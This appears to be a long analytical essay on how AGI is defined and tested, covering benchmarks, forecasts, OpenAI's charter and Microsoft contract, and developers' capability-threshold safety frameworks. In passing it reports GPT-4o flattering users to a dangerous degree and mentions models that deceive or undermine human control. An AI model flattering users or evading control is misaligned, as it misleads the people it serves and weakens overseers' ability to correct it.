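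The reply is also about breadth, so it does little to defend autonomy or superhuman ability. Aguirre can accept that general models are cheap and still insist that people direct them. Keeping the laboratories' more ambitious promises, such as curing most diseases, may take more than his tools can do. He thinks tools will be enough, but nobody yet knows whether he is right.

Third, a laboratory can stop using the word and still pursue AGI. OpenAI uses "AGI" much less than it used to, and Amodei prefers "powerful AI", but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given up trying to build it. The heads of several laboratories have called for slower development, but that would not change the goal. This is a limited objection to the ICML paper, because it addresses researchers, who can ask for clearer definitions when they review papers and award grants, whatever the companies do. It is a stronger objection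 to the hope that better language will redirect the industry. Siddarth and colleagues had avoided the problem by criticizing what laboratories do, whatever they call it.

The term "AGI" does have some persuasive power, because it makes very different products sound like steps towards one great achievement. Son might have had a smaller audience if he had promised the president many data centres and better office software.

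### Do the two camps want the same thing?

Both camps want companies to stop spending most of their money on machines that do everything without people, and both favor AI that helps experts. Aguirre lists the concentration of power and the mass automation of jobs before runaway AI among the dangers. Siddarth and colleagues wrote that AI safety researchers mostly accept autonomous general AI as necessary or inevitable and try to limit the damage, which they compared to diversifying the French aristocracy before the Revolution. Their description of safety researchers does not fit Aguirre, who wants nobody to build autonomous general AI.

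The agreement is less complete in particular cases. The critics did not assess most of the systems below, so most of the verdicts are inferred from their principles.

| System | Safety proposals | Economists and ethicists |
|---|---|---|
| A protein-structure predictor for medical research | Permit, with care about biological weapons | Welcome |
| Driverless lorries that replace most drivers | Permit, since the system is narrow | Object, unless drivers get work at least as good |
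| Software that decides who gets a loan, without giving reasons | Leave to ordinary regulation | Object |
| A superhuman Scientist AI that belongs to one company | Bengio would favour it if it worked as intended | Object to one company having so much power |
| A highly capable general agent that volunteers build and anyone can download | Oppose, since nobody could guarantee control | Divided, since it spreads power but may replace workers |

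The lorry and loan cases show that leaving out one of Aguirre's three properties does not protect many of the people the first camp worries about. A narrow system can put someone out of work or deny them a mortgage, and neither a rule against AGI nor the *Statement on Superintelligence* would restrict such a system. The volunteers' agent shows the opposite problem. Siddarth and colleagues think that technology should be decentralized and open to wide participation, but once anybody can download a dangerous system, no one can switch it off.

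Aguirre's caps would restrain the largest companies first, which the economists and ethicists should like. But somebody would have to monitor computation and control chips around the world, and that would give them a lot of power. Siddarth and colleagues argue that central planners tend to fail because they cannot take in what people on the ground know. This objection may be weaker here, because counting chips requires much less local knowledge than running an economy. The bigger danger is that governments and a few approved companies would use the controls to protect themselves from competition.

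The deepest disagreement is about what would happen if researchers solved the technical problem of control. The statement's signatories would then be willing to lift the prohibition if the public agreed. Aguirre leaves open the possibility of more autonomous systems one day, though he thinks many of the risks would remain. Siddarth and colleagues think a machine that reliably did what its owner wanted could make matters worse, because the owner would no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

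## 2023 to 2026: attempts to define AGI and test for it

A company that promises to build AGI and a government that wants to ban it both need a way to tell whether a machine qualifies. From 2023, researchers tried to develop one, while others said the latest models were already AGI.

### The first announcements

In 2023 a team at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, about an early version of GPT-4. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, summarizes their evidence as GPT-4's ability to solve unfamiliar problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. Hardly anyone disputed this ability, but Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that people disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence, and that the field had no agreed rule for deciding. The word "sparks" made the question harder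 to settle, since readers could take it to mean either that AGI had begun or that it hadn't.

That October, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, arguing that language models were already general in five respects: the topics they covered, the tasks they could do, the kinds of input they accepted, the languages they spoke, and their ability to learn a new task from instructions. They considered the last the most important. A narrow system can do only the tasks its engineers had in mind, but anyone can give a language model a task that nobody planned for, such as finding pairs of opposites with the same number of letters.

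They compared these models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. It was slow and had very little memory, but people could program it for any kind of calculation. Nobody now denies that it was a general-purpose computer just because later ones were better.

Language models were much less reliable than ENIAC, though, whose sums were right when it was working. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth has to come with a minimum standard of performance. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had granted that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes, but thought that fixing every flaw would take a superintelligence. Being free of flaws is a much higher standard than the minimum Morris and colleagues asked for.

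They also warned that the way a test is scored can create a false threshold. Suppose a model has to give five-digit answers and gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability rises from 50% to 90%, the share of completely correct answers rises from about 3% to 59%. Scoring only whole answers can therefore make an ability seem to appear abruptly, even when scoring each digit would show steady improvement.

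*Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) placed the essay in a long line of premature announcements. In September, Sam Altman had announced, perhaps as a joke, that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally, then retracted the claim within hours. Repeated premature announcements are a good reason to ask for a test of AGI.

### What the DeepMind grid leaves open

The "Levels of AGI" grid, which sorts systems by performance and by whether they are narrow or general, deals with the dispute by allowing more than one answer. Morris and colleagues matched several earlier definitions of AGI to rows of the general column:

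| Level | Standard on most tasks | Definition of AGI that roughly fits |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Generality is enough |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg's, and Suleyman's money-making test |
| Expert | 90th percentile | None that they name |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile | The one in OpenAI's charter |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Superintelligence |

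So in 2023 one person could say that AGI had arrived and another that it hadn't, without disagreeing about what any machine could do.

But the grid is only a plan for a test. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to include, how many a system must pass, and whether some should be compulsory, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. They expect the pass mark to be very high but below 100%, because no person can do everything either.

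A model's level depends heavily on what share of tasks counts as "most tasks". A model that reaches the 50th percentile on 92% of tasks and the 90th percentile on 70% would be expert if "most" means more than half, competent if it means 90%, and only emerging if it means 95%.

It is also much easier to show that a machine has not reached a level than that it has. One task that people can typically do and the machine can't is enough to show that it falls short. To show that it has reached the level, testers have to keep inventing tasks until the remaining failures are too odd to matter, and a determined critic can always look for another failure.

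Morris and colleagues thought the most extreme risks were most likely to emerge at the top two levels. They added that the order in which a system acquires skills may also matter, and that a machine that is strong in chemical engineering but weak in ethical reasoning could be dangerous. The grid would not show this imbalance, because it gives only one overall level.

### Marking a machine like a person

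In October 2025 *A Definition of AGI* proposed scoring AI systems as a percentage, with up to ten points in each of ten domains and 100 as the score of an AGI. The paper's 33 authors, who include Marcus and Bengio, based the scoring on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups according to which test scores tend to go together. Most modern intelligence tests draw on this theory.

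| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

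Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which includes remembering last week's conversation and following a user's preferences without reminders. They lost points on retrieval because they hallucinated.

The authors gave the domains equal weights to reward breadth, and acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. To see how much this matters, give three domains 20% each and let the other seven share the remaining 40% equally. If the favoured three are knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, GPT-5 gets

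0.2 × (90 + 100 + 100) + (0.4 ÷ 7) × 280 = 58 + 16 = 74%

where 280 is the sum of its percentages in the other seven domains. If the favoured three are the memory domains, it gets

0.2 × (40 + 0 + 40) + (0.4 ÷ 7) × 490 = 16 + 28 = 44%

The same test results put GPT-5 either three quarters of the way to AGI or less than halfway, depending on how the ten domains are weighted. GPT-4 gets 41% with the first set of weights and 24% with the second. But no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain. The scores are therefore good evidence of progress, but not of how far models still are from AGI.

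A machine with full marks in every domain gets 100% however anyone weights them. So if people accept the ten domains and the marking, this definition does set a definite threshold for AGI. As with Grace's strict version of "human-level", a machine reaches the threshold only when its weakest ability meets the required standard.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the scores at all, because excellent mathematics does not make up for having no memory. He uses a family of averages:

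M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give weak domains more weight, and as p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (his figure for the ordinary average) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

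The motive is sensible, since *A Definition of AGI* itself warns that a system with 90% overall but 0% for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. But a single zero makes M(p) zero whenever p is zero or less, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5 gets 16% at p = 0 only because of that replacement, and a number a thousand times smaller would halve the result. He points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's score of 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. That is weak support, because he could have produced many other figures by choosing a different range for p.

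Another disagreement is about workarounds for poor memory. A model with a large working memory can read a company's whole program again for each job instead of remembering it, and a search engine can make up for unreliable recall. *A Definition of AGI* calls these "capability contortions" and says they give a brittle illusion of generality. Someone who judges machines only by results, as Bostrom does, would not care how a machine remembers.

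*A Definition of AGI* also lists several dangerous or disruptive kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic, AI that can do all of AI research, and AI that makes human workers obsolete. A model's score of 57% doesn't measure how close it is to any of these.

### The *Nature* essay and its critics

In February 2026 *Nature* published an essay by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, which argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. Johnson, who wrote about the essay for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. At the lowest, a machine can read, write and hold a conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. At the middle level, a machine wins olympiad gold medals and solves doctoral-level problems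 in several fields. At the highest, it makes revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that the leading models have reached the first two levels, and that few people reach the third.

They argue that critics ask more of machines than of people. Nobody is infallible or good at everything, and people judge each other's intelligence only from what they do and say. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They think clear cases are enough, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

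Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, replied that the comparison is unfair because people know how language models work, and that training them to predict text explains their behaviour without any need to suppose that they are intelligent. But something can be intelligent even if people know how it works. A complete explanation of the brain would give no reason to doubt that people are intelligent. Bergen, who co-wrote the essay, also told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged, so less is known than Vannacci suggests.

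The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better version of the argument in the discussion at Daily Nous. A big enough table could list a good reply to every possible conversation, and a machine that looked up the replies would behave intelligently without being intelligent. So behaviour is evidence of intelligence only when combined with knowledge of what produced it. Maudlin compares this to buying an apple, where a glance is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but not in a town full of people who make convincing fakes. The argument shows that passing tests doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it leaves open whether a language model is more like the table or more like a person.

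For the dispute about danger it matters little either way, since, as Krakovna argued, the risk depends on what a machine can do.

Other commenters at Daily Nous questioned the essay's standard. Daniel Story pointed out that the essay defines AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks people can do, then dismisses tasks that need a body as a human-centred prejudice, which is hard to reconcile with using people as the standard. Kenny Easwaran accepted that people are more general than thermostats, but thought that some animals, and now some AI systems, have a different range of abilities from ours, so neither is "more general" than the other.

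The most practically important objection is about reliability. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that companies train models to do well on tests, and that the models do worse when conditions change slightly. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models stayed confident, a difference that a test recording only the ratings would have missed.

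Some of their other evidence now looks weak. They played down AI's solutions to open mathematics problems as recombinations of known techniques, often applied to obscure questions. But by July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which was well known and decades old. They also cited Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but this was a forecast, and firms can be slow to adopt even very capable AI.

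### September 2026

In the spring of 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still spoke of AGI as something in the future, saying in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman praised Turing for replacing the ill-defined question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test. He offered no such test for AGI, but said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived".

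AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. The society, which publishes a journal on AGI, compared Astra's results with the tests researchers had proposed over the decades, and found that none of those tests was generally accepted. Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, but 72.6% on a test of computer use, 57.9% on a test of command-line work, and 41.4% on a test of automating office work. The society had no direct results for Astra on some of the proposed abilities, and for the Turing test it relied on evidence from earlier GPT models.

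Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. According to OpenAI, an internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and checked it. The society pointed out that the result is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof. Someone who thinks in terms of Drexler's services can add up the achievements of several systems, but someone who defines AGI as a single machine cannot.

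In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser asked three veterans of the field, who also disagreed. Agüera y Arcas still thought AGI had come with the first language models. Joscha Bach said a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it was faster than he was but lacked a creative spark and did nothing he couldn't do himself, although doing what a person can do would seem to be enough under the definition he had helped to popularize.

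### One model, two scores

The most-quoted number in September came from ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of tests based on Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. The player gets a simple visual game with no instructions and has to work out the rules, the goal and a way to win. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human standard. About 500 members of the public had tried the games, and the standard for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it.

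ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two set-ups. In the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, it kept its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condensed the record when it grew too long. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried both at several settings for how much the model reasons:

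| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the memory features and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning and no memory features, and the higher-scoring runs also cost less.

OpenAI announced the 99.9% score. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared this with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without saying that Sol was tested with the standard set-up. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, still a very large improvement in less than a year.

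The set-up had already affected Sol's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and later its oldest moves as well, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Turning on the two memory features raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The team behind Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the toolkit and about 30% without it, though the team was testing its own product.

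There is a case for treating either of Astra's scores as the real one. A person who forgot all their thoughts after every move would play badly, and nobody would call that a fair test of their intelligence. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard set-up, and *A Definition of AGI* might count software that saves and condenses a model's thoughts as another workaround for a poor memory. The two scores measure different things, so people who want to know what an AI can do first have to decide how much of the surrounding software counts as part of it.

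It is also unclear which score counts as "human level". ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, but the score also measures efficiency, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. If the private games are about as hard, Astra's 62.7% in the standard set-up was above the human average. With the memory features and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency.

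ARC Prize nevertheless does not call Astra an AGI. This is consistent with what it said when it launched the test, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real-life situations lack.

Because of its cost, a machine can meet one definition and fail another. Astra learned the games with fewer actions than people needed, but its best run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished, so the same money would have bought over a thousand human attempts. Astra would not have met the definition in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which requires machines to be cheaper than people as well as better.

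### Forecasts of what, exactly?

That survey remains the clearest evidence of how much a forecast's wording matters, because the same group of researchers gave dates almost seventy years apart for automating every task and for automating every occupation. Two forecasts from November 2026 are worded in other ways. Shane Legg made one, which Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the other in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

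| Forecaster | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2116 |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028, provisionally |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
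| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The wording does not explain the whole difference between 2047 and 2028. The recent forecasters are different people, and they had seen three more years of progress. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

But the recent forecasts can be compared with each other. Legg has long defined AGI by the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and "minimal" suggests that nothing more is necessary. A machine that beats top experts at virtually everything would surely meet that standard, so anyone who gives the expert milestone a 65% chance must give minimal AGI at least that, and probably a good deal more. Legg and the most confident author at the AI Futures Project therefore disagree about how fast AI is moving, even though both say 65%. The author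 who says 35% may agree with Legg.

The forecast about AI researchers concerns a narrower ability, close to part of Karnofsky's PASTA. It could come true while AI is still poor at many things people do, and some people would then say that AGI had arrived.

### No single point, or one with blurred edges?

Aguilera Briones comes close to arguing that tests for AGI keep failing because there is nothing for them to find. He checked the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 and five kinds of definition. The claim passed only under the definition based on task performance. It failed under the DeepMind levels, the ten domains and Chollet's efficient learning, and there was too little evidence to judge it under definitions based on economic value. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so another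 researcher might get somewhat different results. But he plausibly explains that the definitions measure different things, and that more evidence about what machines can do won't settle which of those things people ought to care about.

Chen and colleagues would say that this proves too little. Adulthood has no exact beginning either, and countries set it at different ages, but a six-year-old is not an adult and a forty-year-old is. Similarly, people could argue for a few years about whether AGI has arrived, though the answer would be clear before and after that period.

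This works for adulthood because its signs arrive at roughly the same time. If people stopped growing at ten, became able to have children at thirty and gained good judgement at seventy, they would probably not have a single word for adulthood. So it matters whether AI systems' abilities improve together.

Krakauer tried to measure this with a method from intelligence research. If models that do well on one test also do well on the others, a single number for each model can account for most of the differences in their scores. In people, such a number typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. Across 19 language models and five tests, it accounted for 90%. On a set of four tests, it accounted for 92% among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when companies began to train models specially for reasoning. This suggests that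 AI abilities used to rise almost together but have become less closely linked.

However, the 92% comes from eight models and the 64% from four, which Krakauer says are too few to confirm the change. Later models had also nearly reached the maximum on some of the tests, which leaves little difference between their scores and can make a correlation disappear. The early figures may also be too high, because newer models were better than older ones at everything.

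The record since 2023 is stronger evidence against a single point at which AI becomes AGI. By 2023 language models could attempt almost any written task. By 2025 they were winning olympiad medals but still had almost no long-term memory. In September 2026 a model learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people but scored 41% on office automation. Whichever of these abilities someone takes as the mark of AGI, other people can point to one that came years earlier or hasn't come yet.

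The idea that AGI arrives at a blurred point in time could still hold if progress is fast. If the AI Futures Project is right, machines may soon satisfy nearly all the definitions, and in 2050 people may say that AGI arrived in the 2020s without caring about the exact year. If the last abilities take as long as the surveyed researchers expected in 2023, the argument could go on for most of the century. Anyone who needs a date before then can choose a definition, a test and a set-up in advance, as the parties to some contracts have tried to do. That gives them an observable point, although nobody else has to accept it as the right one.

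## 2023 to 2026: safety plans built on AGI and on specific capabilities

OpenAI tied a safety promise and a commercial contract to the arrival of AGI. The promise has never taken effect, and the parties to the contract later tied its main terms to fixed dates instead.

### A promise and a contract

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a project with good values and a concern for safety came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

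To keep this promise, OpenAI has to judge a rival's values, carefulness and chance of success, and it has a stake in each judgment. The trigger also works badly in a close race. If three laboratories each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, each can say that the other two should stop and help it. If Brockman was right in September 2026 that OpenAI's models were already there, the promise is obsolete, because no rival can get there first. If he was wrong but the forecasts of AGI before 2028 are right, a rival may already meet the condition.

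No laboratory has stepped aside. Euronews (2026) pointed out that the principles Altman published in April 2026 omit the promise, although the charter was still on OpenAI's website that June.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, an investor since 2019, licensed only technology from before AGI and left OpenAI's board to decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, while the leaked definition required $100 billion in profit. Competition could push prices so low that AI did most of the world's work without earning OpenAI that much, and a chatbot might earn that much from advertising while doing few people's jobs.

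OpenAI and Microsoft revised the deal in October 2025. Willison, a programmer who has tracked the clause's wording, quotes the new terms. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI would also keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft could now pursue AGI without OpenAI.

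The panel meant that OpenAI was no longer the only judge, but the experts would still have had to apply a disputed idea with a lot of money at stake. If OpenAI took in $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft a fifth of it, each year the panel spent arguing would be worth $10 billion to Microsoft.

In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process had not changed, but two months later they amended the agreement again. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reports that OpenAI may now offer all its services through any cloud provider. The companies also announced that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technology's progress, and that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032. Brockman's statement that AGI had arrived therefore did not affect those payments, whereas a formal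 declaration a year earlier could have been worth billions.

Dates suit a commercial contract because both sides mostly want certainty. They are less useful for safety because no one can set in advance the date when AI will become dangerous. Safety planners needed a trigger that people could observe and that had some connection to the danger.

### From a harm to a safeguard

Shevlane and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed testing AI models for particular dangerous abilities. They listed nine, including cyberattack, deception, political strategy, acquiring weapons and building other AI systems, but did not list generality or human-level ability. They suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. The model would not need every ability itself, because people or other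 AI systems could supply some of them.

Developers turned this idea into capability thresholds, each a stated level of one dangerous ability at which a developer must have specific safeguards. Setting a threshold takes four steps.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* begins with the harm it covers. It defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. An epidemic started on purpose would qualify.

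Next, the developer asks what stops people from causing that harm now, and which AI ability would remove the obstacle. For example, someone with basic scientific training may be able to find a published method for growing a virus, but not to work out why an attempt failed. In that case, the ability to worry about is expert help with laboratory problems. A model could have that ability even if it couldn't do ordinary tasks such as planning a holiday.

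The developer then tests for that ability. An inexpensive test is to ask the model difficult questions about laboratory work. A better one compares people who have the model with people who don't. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes giving novices a simulation of the important steps in an attack, in sequence, and measuring how much access to the model raises their success rate. In an invented example, if 4 out of 40 novices finished without the model and 14 out of 40 with it, the rate would have risen from 10% to 35%. The developer has to decide beforehand how large a rise is too large, since the experiment can't determine that.

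Finally, the plan ties safeguards to levels of capability. OpenAI has two. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well, because a thief or the model itself might do damage before release.

A test can also be inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, although it had not confirmed this. Acting on such uncertainty is an advantage over the AGI clause in Microsoft's contract, which left the existing terms in place when there was doubt.

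The three leading developers track overlapping but different dangers:

| Developer and date | Dangers it tracks | What it does about them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Requires safeguards before release, or during development at the higher level |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and models that might undermine human control | Sets levels of security against theft, and reviews the case for safety before release |
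| Anthropic, August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, chemical and biological weapons | Publishes reports on the risk that remains after safeguards |

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying it would address the risk through rules on how people use its products. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Choosing which dangers to track involves a judgement about what matters, much as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found with definitions of AGI. But readers can see which harm a developer left out and object to that, which is harder when the judgement is contained in the term "AGI".

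Thresholds also suit people who disagree about how AI will progress. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed commitments of this kind. Open Philanthropy observed that such commitments are compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress, because they take effect only if a model reaches the threshold. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away gives up little by promising to guard a model that can help make a virus.

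### The European Union's test

The European Union's AI Act classifies models by their generality and by how they compare with other models, rather than with humans. A model is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes this for any general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, though a developer can try to show otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as how many people use it. Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

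The law therefore compares models with other models, whereas definitions of AGI compare them with people and company thresholds are tied to a particular harm. Regulators can apply a limit on computation quickly, before anyone has agreed what a model can do, but computation measures danger only indirectly. Many of the models covered by this part of the law may be harmless. The program that generated toxic molecules in 2022 would fall outside it, because that program was not general-purpose.

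Models trained with less computation than the EU's threshold will also become more capable over time, as would models trained within Aguirre's caps. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. That is less than ten times the EU's figure, so at recent rates of improvement a developer could train equally capable models below the threshold within about two years. The Commission can revise the threshold and will probably have to.

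In practice, the EU's approach has moved closer to that of the companies. A code of practice from July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists four specific risks for them to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The EU still uses generality to determine which developers must do this work, but has them look for particular abilities.

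### An invented timeline

Suppose dangerous abilities arrive years before people agree that AGI has. One government's plan starts when a panel of experts says AGI exists, while another's uses capability thresholds.

| Year | What the best model can do | The plan that waits for AGI | The plan with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps novices to grow a dangerous virus | Nothing | Developers block such requests and guard the model against theft |
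| 2 | Breaks into power companies' networks | Nothing | Defenders get the model months before anyone else |
| 3 | Doubles the pace of its developer's research | Nothing | Outside reviewers examine how the developer uses AI internally |
| 4 | Does most office jobs, but cannot remember last week's work | The panel starts to argue | Safeguards continue |
| 7 | Learns a job from experience, as people do | The panel agrees, and safeguards begin | Safeguards continue |

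By year 7, novices under the first government have been able to get help with the virus for six years. This could happen even if the experts carefully applied a sensible definition, because long-term memory may have little to do with growing a virus.

The first government could have chosen a weaker definition. "Levels of AGI" classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as an "emerging" AGI, so a plan triggered at that level would have started early enough. But the plan would also have required expensive safeguards on models that could barely do arithmetic, and the government might have faced pressure to drop them by the time they were needed. A trigger based on AGI can be too early or too late, and would coincide with the virus only by luck.

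The second government's plan depends on its tests. If they miss the ability for a year, novices have unprotected access for that year, which is bad but much better than six years. The plan also depends on the government having thought of the right dangers. If thousands of supermarkets let similar AI agents do their purchasing in year 5, and a shared flaw left shops empty in several countries, neither government's plan would have prevented the shortages. The second government may also have been more confident that it was prepared.

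### What thresholds miss

Developers can only set thresholds for harms they foresee. When GPT-4o flattered users to a dangerous degree in 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not specifically tracked flattery. The harm was well below what OpenAI's framework calls severe, so the framework did not fail as written. But the episode shows that a company can test elaborately for some dangers and still overlook one that millions of users encounter within days.

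Testing models one at a time can also miss dangers that come from several models together. In Critch and Krueger's example of a system that becomes unstoppable by using another group's algorithm, both groups might have passed every test. Gradual loss of control is even harder to catch this way, because it can happen without any single model or ability reaching a dangerous level.

Companies wrote these thresholds, mostly run the tests themselves and can change the rules. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line in OpenAI's framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This exception applies in a race, which is the situation that most worried OpenAI in its charter. OpenAI may still have good reasons for it, since a cautious company can't protect anyone if it loses all its customers. In February 2026,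 Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause.

Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in these self-assessments. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, judged in May that a risk report from Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and imprecise questions, and METR's earlier work had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. This is a smaller version of the threshold claim's mistake, with the ability to replace a researcher as the threshold instead of AGI.

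### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, led to a dispute over the company's threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, which was set at about a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026) compares the public version of the report with the private one that METR read. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

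METR published its conclusions on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

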